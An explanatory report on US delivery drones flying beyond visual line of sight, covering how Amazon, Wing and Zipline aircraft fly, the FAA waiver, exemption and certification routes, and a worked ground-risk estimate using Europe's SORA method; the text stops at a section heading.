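# Delivery drone crashes and the approval of flight beyond visual line of sight

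## How delivery drones fly and why line of sight matters

A delivery drone is a small aircraft with nobody on board that carries a package from a base to a customer's address, releases it and flies home. The best-known services in the United States are Amazon's Prime Air; Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet; and Zipline, a California company that also flies medical supplies in Africa. Software plans the flights, which take the drones several miles from base, too far for anyone there to see them. This is called flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning that neither the pilot nor an observer can see the drone unaided.

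According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a 2016 US regulation called Part 107 requires a small drone's pilot, or a network of observers, to keep the drone in view for the whole flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. A company that wants to deliver across a city therefore needs the FAA's permission, and the agency has to judge in advance whether a drone that nobody is watching will keep clear of other aircraft and of people below. The FAA has proposed a rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but for now it decides applicant by applicant. Delivery drones have crashed, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents.

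### How much is flying

In late November 2026 Mint reported, citing Amazon, that Prime Air drones "fly nearly 6,000 a day". It is unclear whether Amazon was counting deliveries or flights, but the difference is probably small because each delivery takes one round trip. Greenawalt (2026) had reported thousands of deliveries a day from 11 US sites, each covering about 175 square miles, and hundreds of thousands of packages since January, in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, published on Amazon's own news site on 19 August.

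This growth is very recent. As of November 2025, Amazon's last public total was a little over 100 deliveries, from 2023 (FLYING, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). In March 2026, the head of Prime Air told staff that the service would complete one million deliveries that year (Gokmen, 2026, *Amazon says it plans to expand drone deliveries to 500 US cities*). Amazon aims for 500 million a year by 2030, or about 1.4 million a day, some 230 times the November rate.

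Zipline has made the most deliveries of the three. It had completed more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries by 15 July 2026, a million of them in the preceding year, according to Popa (2026) in *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*. Many of those flights took place outside the United States and with an older aircraft, so the total is a poor guide to experience over American suburbs. That is changing. By the summer of 2026, US flights made up more than 70% of Zipline's daily volume, according to *Amazon Wants 500 Drone Cities. Washington Cleared the Runway* from DroneXL, a drone industry news site.

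Wing claims to have made more than one million deliveries worldwide and, as of 3 September 2026, to be making thousands a day. DroneXL's *Wing* (2026) partly checks these figures against Walmart's count of over 400,000 drone deliveries in the 89 days to 30 April, or roughly 4,500 a day, which covers both Wing and Zipline. The FAA has authorised far more flights than that for Wing alone, up to 400 a day from each of 368 bases, or 147,200 a day in total.

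### One delivery, from launch to return

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, has six motors and a set of staggered wings. It rises and descends vertically like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a study by the consultancy Environmental Science Associates (ESA), gives the fullest timetable of its flight. Amazon supplied the heights and times, which describe a representative flight rather than a logged one.

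Most of the decisions come before take-off. Amazon's planning software assigns the flight to a drone, sets its path and "deconflicts" it, or schedules and routes flights so that Amazon's own drones do not meet. The drone is also to avoid densely occupied places such as roadways and public gathering spots, according to an appendix to the FAA's draft environmental assessment for Tampa. At Wing, pilots still make the safety decisions about local weather and air traffic at this stage, and complete FAA-approved training to do so, according to the company's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*.

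Once staff have loaded the package and the drone has clearance, it climbs straight up to 115 feet in about 15 seconds. It then tips into forward flight so that its wings take over the lifting. Over the next 40 seconds, it accelerates to 58.3 knots (67 mph) and climbs to its cruising height, typically 200 feet on the way out.

During the cruise, the drone follows the path it received on the ground. The software only has to decide when to leave that path, mainly because another aircraft is near. For this, Amazon uses cameras and onboard computer vision, which it says can detect aeroplanes, helicopters, balloons and paragliders. This is a detect-and-avoid system, meaning the equipment and procedures a drone uses to find other aircraft and keep clear of them. A remote pilot oversees the flight.

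Near the address, the MK30 slows, drops to 140 feet and hovers above the delivery point. It then descends vertically for 27 seconds, to 13 feet. The flight plan made on the ground helps least here, because it can't include everything that will be in the yard when the drone arrives. The drone needs a correct height reading from its altitude sensors and a view of what is underneath. Amazon says the aircraft can detect and steer around trampolines or clotheslines missing from satellite imagery. AVweb's *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities* (2026) describes how cameras and other sensors also inform the decision whether to release the package. If the system detects a person, animal or object within 5 metres of the delivery point, it aborts the delivery. Otherwise, two doors open under the fuselage and the package falls to the ground.

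The drone spends four seconds at that height and then climbs for 30 seconds to 197 feet. It flies home at 279 to 377 feet, above the 180 to 279 feet it used on the way out, so drones flying in opposite directions along a route use different height bands. At the base it stops above its assigned pad, descends for 35 seconds and shuts down its motors. The stages other than cruising take a little over four minutes in total. Cruising to a customer at the edge of the 7.5-mile service radius takes nearly seven minutes each way, so even the longest delivery flight should take less than 20 minutes.

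If the drone cannot continue, it makes what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. Unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or, in rare cases, several system failures at once can trigger one. According to FLYING, the MK30 switches to vertical flight, scans its surroundings with its perception system and looks for a clear place to land. So the software also chooses the landing spot, which may be a lawn or verge that no Amazon employee has seen. A recovery crew then collects the drone.

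It is less clear how far a person can intervene during a flight. The best evidence concerns Amazon's older MK27. FAA representatives watched nine demonstration flights on 14 and 15 July 2020, and PaxEx.Aero reports that these included a successful remote abort through the drone's "Flight Termination System". This shows that Amazon once gave people a way to end a flight remotely, but not that MK30 pilots have the same command. Ending a flight is also a much cruder intervention than steering around a crane.

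### Three ways to put a package down

Wing's drone, the Hummingbird, also takes off vertically and cruises on a wing. It usually flies between 150 and 300 feet at 51 knots, according to AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston*, then hovers at 23 feet and lowers the package on a line. Zipline's Platform 2, or P2, stops at about 300 feet and lowers a "droid" on a retractable tether. The droid is a streamlined box with its own shrouded propeller. New Atlas describes it as self-steering, with a downward-facing camera among its sensors.

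The table draws on the works above and on DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026) and *Zipline* (2026). Wing's weights are maximum take-off weights, while Amazon's and Zipline's are empty weights, so they are not directly comparable.

| Aircraft | Weight | Payload | Height at delivery | Release | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 78 lb | 5 lb | 13 ft | Free fall | None in FAA filings |
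| Wing Hummingbird (two versions) | 14 lb or 24 lb | up to 2.7 lb or 6.6 lb | 23 ft | Line | None in FAA filings |
| Zipline P2 | 55 lb | 8 lb | 300 ft | Steered droid on a line | Yes |

Amazon's drone drops its package in free fall, which needs no winch but brings the heaviest of the three aircraft down among the fences, branches and cables of a back garden. Wing's drone lowers its package on a line but hovers only ten feet higher than Amazon's, so it is still exposed to these obstacles, though it is far lighter. Zipline's drone hovers well above almost anything in a residential street, and only its droid and tether descend into the garden.

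Zipline still flies an older design, the P1, under FAA approval in Arkansas and Missouri. The FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) describes the P1 as a fixed-wing aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds that takes off from a launcher, returns to a wire that catches it, and carries an emergency parachute. It cannot hover, and it drops its packages by parachute.

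### What a pilot does by eye

A pilot who can see the drone can spot other aircraft and get out of their way, and can also notice hazards below and around the drone, such as a crane, a wire, or a child running into the yard. CSIS argues that regulators should treat these two tasks separately because they depend on different things. The number of people living under a route helps predict the harm a falling drone might do, but it is a poor guide to the chance of meeting a low-flying aeroplane, since some thinly populated places have plenty of low-flying aircraft.

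Several methods can substitute for the remote pilot's eyesight in avoiding aircraft. People on the ground can watch the sky, or a ground-based surveillance system can show the pilot nearby traffic. The drone's operator can also use ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Wing uses ADS-B for a first assessment of the airspace and detect-and-avoid technology for threats in flight, according to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*. ADS-B can't reveal an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, which is the reason for onboard cameras like Amazon's. A separate traffic management network, which the FAA still describes as under development, is meant to prevent conflicts between drones by letting operators share and coordinate their flights.

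When a drone flies beyond its pilot's sight, planning and sensors have to replace the pilot's watch for hazards. Route planners use maps, satellite pictures and knowledge of where people gather. Sensors then have to detect anything that has changed since, such as a crane put up that morning. A pilot who could see the drone would also notice it wobbling or sinking, but a remote operator depends on onboard checks like those Wing says its software runs constantly during every flight.

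An observer half a mile away would probably miss a clothesline too, but observers don't rely on the drone's sensors. A faulty altitude reading cannot mislead someone who can see that the drone is about to hit the ground. Flying without an observer removes this independent check unless the operator builds another one.

### Out of sight and autonomous

Flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and autonomy can each exist without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably. BVLOS means that no one can see the drone, while autonomy is how much the drone decides without a person.

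People can still make the important judgements when a drone flies beyond visual line of sight. An FAA letter on an exemption for UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, sets out a plan for pilots in Kentucky to fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. Either observers at the site watch the airspace, or a surveillance display shows the pilot possible conflicts and the pilot decides what to do about them. Conversely, a drone can fly a programmed route and land itself while its owner watches from the same field.

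Amazon's engineers described their detect-and-avoid system to the FAA and demonstrated it in front of inspectors. FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reported that after the agency's approval in 2024, remote pilots replaced human observers while the onboard system did most of the avoiding. The evidence a regulator should ask for depends on whether the pilot or the software does most of the avoiding. An operator like UPS has to show that its pilots get good information early enough to act on it. Amazon has to show that its software detects other aircraft and makes the right move, since the pilot may have little time to correct a mistake.

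### Who approves, who investigates and who reports

The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* lists the agency's responsibilities as certification, production approval and the continued airworthiness of the aircraft. The agency also reviews environmental effects. Delivery companies need a certificate under Part 135, the rule for small commercial air carriers, and separate permission to fly beyond visual line of sight. Zipline's P2 flies under an exemption and a Part 135 certificate, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) for Dallas-Fort Worth. Companies, rather than the FAA, choose where to put their bases, subject to local zoning.

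The NTSB investigates accidents but has no part in these approvals and cannot change a rule or ground a fleet. It does not investigate every case, and both it and the FAA depend partly on operators to tell them what happened. After an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, Amazon reported the event and the FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB declined to investigate, classing it as a "non-action event".

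## Choosing the legal route: waivers, exemptions and certificates

To deliver packages beyond visual line of sight in the United States today, a company needs an air carrier certificate, an exemption for its drone, written limits on where and how it flies, and an environmental review of the places it wants to serve. One sentence in the regulations prevents delivery companies from operating under a single waiver from Part 107, the small-drone rule, as many other drone operators can.

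### Why a Part 107 waiver does not cover delivery

The line-of-sight requirement is in section 107.31. According to the plain-language version in the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers*, a pilot needs a waiver to fly a drone so far away that unaided eyes cannot "clearly determine the position, altitude, attitude, and movement" of the aircraft. Attitude is the angle at which the drone sits in the air.

The eCFR's *Waiver policy and requirements*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, requires waiver applicants to describe the operation completely and justify the claim that it can be safe. The FAA can add any limits it considers necessary. In practice, it asks where and how high the drone will fly, what lies underneath, how the operator will keep it inside the planned area, whether the drone has a system for ending the flight, and what might fall off. Applicants must identify the hazards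 themselves and propose ways to reduce them, and the agency turns down applications that don't. It tries to decide within 90 days.

The evidence is therefore mostly a written argument about one operation. The FAA's instructions set no minimum number of flight hours and no maximum failure rate. Such evidence is reasonable for a drone inspecting a pipeline in an unpopulated area, but it would be weak support for thousands of flights a day over houses.

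The eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver* (section 107.205) gives the ten rules that the FAA may waive, including the line-of-sight rule. But the FAA will not waive that rule to allow "the carriage of property of another by aircraft for compensation or hire". The same restriction applies to only one other rule on the list, which covers operating a drone from a moving vehicle or aircraft. A delivery company could therefore get a waiver to fly several drones with one pilot, but not to fly a customer's parcel out of sight for pay.

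The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for line-of-sight rules allows Zipline to fly small drones beyond the pilot's sight, including where no observer can see them, and allows one pilot to fly more than one at a time. Under section 107.205, Zipline can use the waiver for tests or training, but not for paid deliveries of other people's goods.

Part 107 has two further limits. It covers only drones that weigh less than 55 pounds at take-off, including the package. Amazon's MK30 and a loaded Zipline P2 are too heavy, but Wing's drones and Zipline's older P1 are light enough. Part 107 also excludes "air carrier operations", which generally means carrying property across state borders, as the law firm Wiley explains in *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*.

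### Certifying the company

The first step on the delivery route is a Part 135 certificate, which covers the company rather than the design of its drone. Every applicant goes through the same five-phase process, whether it flies drones or small passenger planes. The FAA issues four types of certificate, the most limited of which allows only one pilot. A "basic" certificate allows up to five pilots and five aircraft. A "standard" certificate has no limit on size, but the company must still get authorisation for each type of operation.

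Wing was the first drone company to go through this process, in 2019, and UPS Flight Forward received the first standard certificate for drones later that year. According to Aviation Today (2019), Wing's approval limited where it could operate and how many drones or pilots it could use at once. UPS had neither limit and could expand to new areas without further approval unless it changed its aircraft or type of service.

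Amazon joined them in August 2020. It was the first company to operate a drone heavier than 55 pounds under a standard certificate, according to the FAA's *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*. Zipline came fourth, on 17 June 2022, and was the first with fixed-wing drones, as Aviation Week's *Zipline Wins FAA Part 135 Ticket For Drone Deliveries* reported.

### Excusing the drone from certification

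Even if a company is certified, section 135.25 requires its aircraft in commercial service to have an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that they are fit to fly. The usual first step is a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design, which for a drone can be based largely on flight testing. Delivery companies have mostly relied on an exemption instead.

The FAA's power to grant an exemption comes from section 44807 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The agency must determine how drones can fly without creating a hazard to the public or to other users of the airspace. It must consider their size, weight, speed and capability, how close they fly to airports and populated areas, and whether they fly over people or out of sight. It must also decide whether the operation needs an airworthiness or pilot certificate.

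Congress amended this section in 2024 to favour approval. The section had required the government to determine "if certain" drones could fly safely, and now requires the FAA to determine "how" they may. Congress also instructed the agency to approve "low-risk" BVLOS operations and named package delivery as an example. But it did not define low risk, and the FAA may impose any condition it needs for safety. The FAA's power under this section expires on 30 September 2033.

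A company applies for an exemption by filing a petition. According to the FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), the company must show that the exemption would not adversely affect safety, or that the operation would be as safe as if it followed the rule. It must also explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole. The FAA then publishes the request and invites comments. It advises companies to apply at least 120 days before they want to fly.

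### Amazon's first exemption

Amazon's exemption, No. 18601, shows how this works over several years. In July 2019 the company asked, in its *Petition for Exemption Under 49 U.S.C. § 44807* (2019), to fly without an airworthiness certificate and to be relieved of a range of pilot, flight and air carrier rules written for aircraft with somebody on board.

The FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2019) lists 17 sections of the regulations that the request affected, including the rules on giving way to other aircraft, minimum altitudes, fuel reserves and pilot qualifications. Some of these matter more for safety than others. A fuel rule written for piloted aeroplanes needs adapting to a battery-powered drone, but the right-of-way rule guards against collisions, which are a danger whether or not a pilot is on board. If the FAA excuses a drone from looking out for other aircraft as a pilot would, the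 drone needs another way to avoid them.

The FAA approved the MK27 in August 2020, about 13 months after the petition. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon Gets FAA OK to Test Package Delivery by Drone* (2020), the nine demonstration flights that July "validated system performance". But nine flights are far too few to show how often the drone would fail in regular service, so for reliability the agency must have relied on other evidence, restrictions, or both.

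One condition of the exemption was that Amazon keep working towards normal certification. The FAA stated that the exemption process "is not intended to replace the normal aircraft type certification process", according to PaxEx.Aero. In May 2026, almost six years later, the agency was still citing Amazon's section 44807 exemption as the basis for the company's deliveries, so the exemption has served as a long-term substitute for a type certificate.

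An earlier Amazon exemption, No. 11290, is an example of how the FAA words its conditions. The FAA restricted it to named kinds of drone weighing less than 55 pounds and required a new petition for any other aircraft. It could suspend the exemption immediately if Amazon broke any condition. Tying permission closely to the aircraft it has reviewed gives the FAA control, but a company has to return to the agency whenever it changes its drone.

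### Adding flight beyond sight and a new drone

The FAA published another petition from Amazon in March 2022, and in August 2023 Amazon asked to revise exemptions 18601B and 18602B (the B marks a second amendment). The FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023) identifies the aircraft as the MK27-2 and says that Amazon would use its own detect-and-avoid system.

This time the request affected five sections of the regulations, chiefly the right-of-way rule. The FAA agreed to let the onboard system replace human observers as the method of avoiding collisions. That is a narrower judgement than deciding that the whole aircraft is reliable, because a drone can be excellent at spotting aeroplanes and still misjudge its height above the ground.

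*Amazon Prime Air gets FAA approval for extended BVLOS drone deliveries* (Oitzman, 2024) reported the approval in early June 2024, nearly ten months after the FAA published Amazon's request. The approval let Amazon serve a larger area around College Station, Texas. FLYING called it a waiver, and people in the industry often use the word that way, but Amazon had asked to amend an exemption, and a Part 107 waiver could not have authorised these deliveries.

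The petition covered the MK27-2, which Amazon was about to replace with the MK30. By 8 November 2024 the FAA had also approved the MK30 to fly BVLOS from Tolleson, near Phoenix, according to Robotics 24/7's *Amazon Prime Air drones take flight in Phoenix, Ariz* (2024). This was about five months after Amazon got permission to fly the MK27-2 without observers at a different site, which was fast for an aircraft with a new airframe. Amazon could reuse much of its argument about how it runs flights, but evidence of the MK27-2's reliability applies to the MK30 only where the two drones share parts, software and ways of failing.

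### Limits on each site

A company with an exemption and a certificate may operate only in the places and ways listed in its operations specifications, a document the FAA attaches to the certificate. To add a city or a new use, the company must ask the FAA to amend that document.

For example, the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026) for Amazon's expansion in Florida covers six bases, in Ruskin, Tampa, Orlando, Tamarac, Riviera Beach and Miami. Under this approval, paragraph B050 of the specifications restricts Amazon to these six, and further expansion may need another amendment. Amazon expects to make up to 1,000 deliveries a day from each base, between 6 a.m. and 10:30 p.m., seven days a week. Together that is up to 6,000 a day, about as many flights as Amazon was making nationwide in November 2026.

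Drone operators also need permission to use the airspace. According to *Section 44807*, the FAA issues exemption holders a "blanket" authorisation, where appropriate, for flights at or below 400 feet in class G airspace, which is not managed by air traffic controllers. Companies need a more specific authorisation near busy airports, where many potential customers live.

### Environmental review

Amending the specifications counts as a federal action, so the FAA must first review its environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act. The agency has completed more than 20 assessments of individual drone delivery proposals, all of which ended in a finding of no significant impact.

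These reviews mainly concern noise, wildlife and historic places. They influence how many flights a company may make and how far its bases must be from homes, but they do not cover whether the drone will crash. A reader could easily mistake the FAA's finding of no significant impact at a site for a safety approval.

They can also take longer than any other visible step. For Florida, the FAA began consulting the US Fish and Wildlife Service on 20 July 2025, and the service agreed nine months later, on 23 April 2026. The state's historic preservation office took only six weeks. The FAA issued its decision in May. A faster safety review would have made little difference unless the wildlife consultation had also been faster.

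The FAA can reuse an old assessment when less is changing. Amazon wanted to use the MK30 for testing and training at Pendleton, Oregon, where the agency had assessed MK27-2 flights in 2022. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) compares the two aircraft and concludes that no new assessment is necessary. The limit stayed at 48 flights a day, in daylight, up to five days a week. The relevant differences were the new drone's noise and the addition of operator training. Reusing the assessment makes sense for noise and wildlife, since the MK30 is lighter and Amazon designed its propellers to be quieter. It would be a poor way to judge reliability, because a quieter drone may still fail in new ways even if it flies the same number of trips.

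### How Wing and Zipline compare

Wing and Zipline also fly under Part 135 and company-specific FAA approvals, but the terms are hard to compare with Amazon's. Wing's current limit of 400 deliveries a day per base is less than half what Amazon plans for each base in Florida, but it applies to far more bases. Zipline has separate approvals for the P1 and the P2.

To make up for the missing certification, Wing can point to its drones' low weight and Zipline to its parachutes. Amazon has neither advantage, at least in FAA filings, so its case should depend more on the drone not failing. An exemption allows the FAA to weigh these differences, as the law requires, but the exemption's limits don't show how the FAA weighed them. A company may be allowed more flights because its evidence was better, or just because it asked for more.

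UPS Flight Forward's exemption, No. 18339, shows how detailed the terms can get. For its plan to fly from Kentucky, UPS asked the FAA to amend conditions 40, 43, 48, 58 and 63 of the third amended version. When an exemption has more than 60 conditions, neither the company that holds it nor an outsider can easily compare the company's obligations with a competitor's.

### The section 927 waiver

Congress created a faster alternative in section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. An ordinary waiver is available only where a regulation provides for one, but this section lets the FAA waive any applicable aviation regulation for a drone if doing so is consistent with aviation safety. *New UAS and AAM Flexibilities from the FAA Merit More Attention*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, calls this "perhaps the most substantial grant of discretion ever provided to the FAA" for drones. The firm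 reads it as covering even the requirements for an airworthy aircraft and a certificated pilot.

The FAA applies the same safety test and does the same safety analysis as for an exemption. The applicant submits its operations and maintenance manuals, emergency procedures, training programme, safety risk analysis and flight history, including hours, flights and accidents. Unlike with an exemption, the applicant does not have to show a public benefit or go through a formal notice and comment period.

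To qualify, an operation should meet at least one of four criteria: it has little effect on the public, serves a valuable but infrequent purpose such as disaster relief, involves a new technology, or would be safer with an earlier decision, for example because crews need time to prepare. The FAA can redirect an applicant to the exemption process at any point. A citywide delivery service could argue that it uses new technology, but would struggle to argue that the public has no interest in it.

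| Route | What the applicant must show | Public comment | Timing | Paid delivery out of sight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 waiver | The operation can be safe under the waiver's terms | No | FAA aims for 90 days | No |
| Section 44807 exemption | No adverse effect on safety, or safety equal to the rule; public benefit | Yes | Apply at least 120 days ahead | Yes, with a Part 135 certificate |
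| Section 927 waiver | Same safety test as an exemption, and a reason to use this route | No | No published target | Possible, if the FAA accepts the request |

In November 2026 the FAA used this power to authorise flights by Skyways, a company whose V2 drone takes off and lands vertically. According to RTTNews (2026), Skyways is allowed to fly from a Shell facility in Gibson, Louisiana, to a Shell platform in the Gulf, to inspect a pipeline route and simulate an equipment delivery. The FAA described this as the first authorisation of its kind for flight beyond visual line of sight from the US coast over the Gulf.

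Few people live under the route, which makes this a natural case for section 927 but a weak precedent for suburban delivery. The FAA did not have to decide how a drone should behave above a garden with a child in it, and the delivery was only simulated.

### The BEYOND trials

The FAA also gathers evidence through BEYOND, a programme it began in 2020 in which state, local and tribal governments lead drone trials. BEYOND replaced an earlier pilot programme in which Wing and UPS took part. In its first phase, participants made more than 70,000 flights, more than 48,000 of them BVLOS, according to ExecutiveGov. The second phase will add as many as eight lead participants, doubling the size of the programme.

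The FAA says the data helped it prepare the proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight. Trials in varied places are useful for this because they expose problems with procedures, airspace and local cooperation that one company's tests might miss. But the number of flights is only modest evidence of reliability, since Amazon, at nearly 6,000 flights a day, would match BEYOND's BVLOS total in a little over eight days. The trials also covered different aircraft doing different jobs, so a good overall record can't show that any particular delivery drone is reliable. The FAA would need failures and flight hours for each design to judge that.

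### Is deciding case by case a good idea?

The best argument for exemptions is that the FAA can match the conditions to the operation. A light drone carrying medicine between two hospitals doesn't need the same restrictions as a heavy one delivering to hundreds of gardens. The FAA can also start small, as it did when Amazon flew under observers' eyes before flying without them, and it can suspend or rescind an exemption if something goes wrong. This caution is very useful when nobody knows how a new type of aircraft will fail.

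Approval delays are real but easy to exaggerate. Amazon waited about 13 months for its first approval and nearly ten for BVLOS, but it may have spent part of that time producing evidence that any serious system would require. CSIS argues for a system in which companies show once that they meet defined standards and then fly in many places without asking again. This would remove a lot of repeated work, but it would also make the first decision far more important, because a mistake would affect every site.

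Secrecy is a more serious weakness. In exemption 11290, the FAA allowed Amazon to identify some of its aircraft in "a confidential filing". Companies have legitimate reasons to protect a design, but residents and outside engineers need to read a safety argument to check it. Section 927 could make this worse. When the FAA decides whether to use that route, it considers whether it could get meaningful public comments without releasing proprietary information. If it could not, that counts in favour of skipping the comments, even though the operations that are hardest to discuss openly may most need outside scrutiny.

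The legal routes also don't define how much risk is acceptable. Section 44807 requires the FAA to determine that a drone does not create a hazard, but an 80-pound aircraft flying over a street always creates some hazard. The requirement to match the safety of an existing rule is no clearer when that rule assumes a pilot on board. FAA officials therefore have to decide how much risk to accept before they can judge whether a company's evidence is good enough.

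## Setting an acceptable risk for people on the ground

Regulators usually express the danger to people below a drone as the number of deaths they expect per hour of flight. They can estimate it by multiplying five numbers:

> expected deaths per flight hour = crash rate × area struck × people per unit area × share of people unsheltered × chance that a person struck is killed

The crash rate is the number of times per flight hour that the drone comes down out of control. Regulators have to decide whether an unplanned landing on a lawn, for example, counts as a crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) treats a "safe contingency landing" as a way of keeping a flight under control. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* treats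 a flight as out of control as soon as an automatic failsafe starts. Amazon's safe contingent landings might therefore count toward its crash rate in Britain but not in the EU.

The area struck is the ground on which the falling drone could hit someone. EASA calls this the critical area and calculates it from the drone's specifications and the angle and speed of impact. The standard model assumes that the drone comes down like an aeroplane. This covers more ground than other kinds of impact, so the estimate is cautious.

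People count as unsheltered if they have no roof or other cover above them that would stop the drone. The chance that a drone kills a person it hits depends mainly on its weight and speed, so a parachute can reduce that chance by slowing the drone.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 flight hours and each crash strikes 20 square metres of ground. The drone flies over a suburb with 1,500 people per square kilometre, 20% of them outdoors, and half of the people it strikes die. All of these figures are assumptions for illustration.

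At that density, an average patch of 20 square metres contains 0.03 people, of whom 0.006 are outdoors. Half of those would die, which gives 0.003 deaths per crash, or about one death in 330 crashes. Multiplying by the crash rate of 0.0001 per flight hour gives 3 deaths per 10 million flight hours.

A fleet making 6,000 flights of 15 minutes a day, close to Amazon's volume in November 2026, flies about 550,000 hours a year. It would crash about 55 times a year, or roughly once a week, but would kill one person every six years on average (0.16 a year). Several years without a death are therefore weak evidence that a service's drones are reliable.

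The next table shows expected deaths per year for the whole fleet at different densities and crash rates, with everything else kept the same.

| People per square km | One crash per 1,000 hours | One crash per 10,000 hours | One crash per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| 1,500 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

The formula multiplies its inputs together, so doubling any of them doubles the answer. The most uncertain inputs therefore matter most. A census gives a reasonable figure for how many people live in a suburb, but an estimate of a new drone's crash rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

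The average density can also be misleading. Imagine 50 children in a playground of 1,000 square metres, or 50,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors. While the drone is above them, the risk per hour is about 170 times higher than in the original example. One second over the playground would add almost a fifth of the risk of the whole 15-minute flight. Routing drones around such places costs very little and saves lives, provided that the planner knows when people gather there.

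### Europe's method and its safety target

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that need permission but not the full certification of a passenger aircraft. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, wrote it. The current version is *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), which EASA adopted in September 2025 and the UK has adapted. Industry helped with the drafting. EASA's *Summary of changes for external consultation* (2023) lists two co-leads for the main document, one from the Swiss aviation authority and one from Wing.

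The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA explains that JARUS chose this so that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft do. Collisions in the air have separate targets. SORA counts only deaths, so a crash that blinds someone doesn't count towards the target. This is partly because authorities can define and record deaths reliably.

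The drone in the example would comfortably meet the target, at 0.3 deaths per million hours. It could crash about once every 3,000 hours and still meet it, which for the fleet above would mean a crash roughly every two days. A drawback of any target based on deaths is that it allows more crashes when each crash is likely to kill fewer people. A commenter in one of EASA's consultations made a similar point about SORA's middle level of assurance, where about 1,000 losses of control are expected to lead to one death, so the target would allow one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours.

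Applicants don't normally do this multiplication themselves. They look up classes in tables, and the classes determine how much evidence they need. *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations for UAS* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) found no explanation in the SORA documents of the time of how the tables followed from the mathematics. JARUS has since published the derivation as Annex F, along with *CasEx*, a free software package that lets anyone rerun the models. This is an improvement because outside engineers can now dispute particular assumptions.

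### The same drone in SORA

The applicant first finds the ground risk class, on a scale from 1 to 10. It depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density anywhere beneath the planned flight area and a surrounding buffer. Suppose the example drone is more than 1 metre but no more than 3 metres across and can't exceed 35 metres per second (78 mph). If the highest density is 1,500 people per square kilometre, the drone is in class 6. Maximum speed means the fastest the drone can be commanded to fly, even if it normally cruises more slowly. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the UK's CAA has since relaxed this rule by letting applicants claim a lower class if software or hardware enforces a speed limit.

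Next, the applicant can subtract points for mitigations. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The applicant can subtract one point for observers who watch the ground, and one or two points each for sheltering, restrictions on where and when the drone flies, and reducing the force of impact, for example with a parachute.

To claim the sheltering point, the applicant must show that the drone is not expected to break through the structure of an ordinary house and that most people below are inside adequate buildings. With 20% of people outdoors, the density of unsheltered people is 300 per square kilometre, which falls within the next band down in the table, so the claim is plausible and the drone moves to class 5. But Amazon would have to show that an aircraft weighing about 80 pounds won't come through a ceiling. Wing, whose drones weigh 14 or 24 pounds, should find that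 much easier.

The applicant then rates the chance of meeting crewed aircraft, from "a" (extremely low) to "d" (high). In the UK, uncontrolled airspace starts at "c" even below 500 feet, because aircraft there can fly low without warning or contact with a controller. The applicant can lower the rating with restrictions agreed before the flight.

The ground and air risk ratings together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI, which sets how strong the evidence must be. A drone in ground class 5 is at level IV if the air risk is a, b or c, and at level VI if it is d. The table shows how other choices would change the result.

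| Case | Final ground class | Level at air risk b | Level at air risk c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example drone with sheltering point | 5 | IV | IV |
| No sheltering point | 6 | V | V |
| Sheltering point and one-point parachute | 4 | III | IV |
| Sheltering point, over 5,000 to 50,000 people per square km | 6 | V | V |

The third row is odd because a parachute makes the drone less dangerous to people below, but the company's required assurance level falls only if the risk of meeting other aircraft is also low. This happens because SORA uses one level to cover both dangers. A single level is simple to administer, but it weakens the incentive to fit a parachute in the airspace where many suburban drones would fly.

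The company must also show that the drone won't escape the area it assessed. The company considers the population within the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at maximum speed, which is 6.3 km for the example drone. At level IV, the UK CAA accepts its lowest grade of containment for a drone like this unless a crowd of more than 400,000 could gather within a kilometre.

### Evidence at each level

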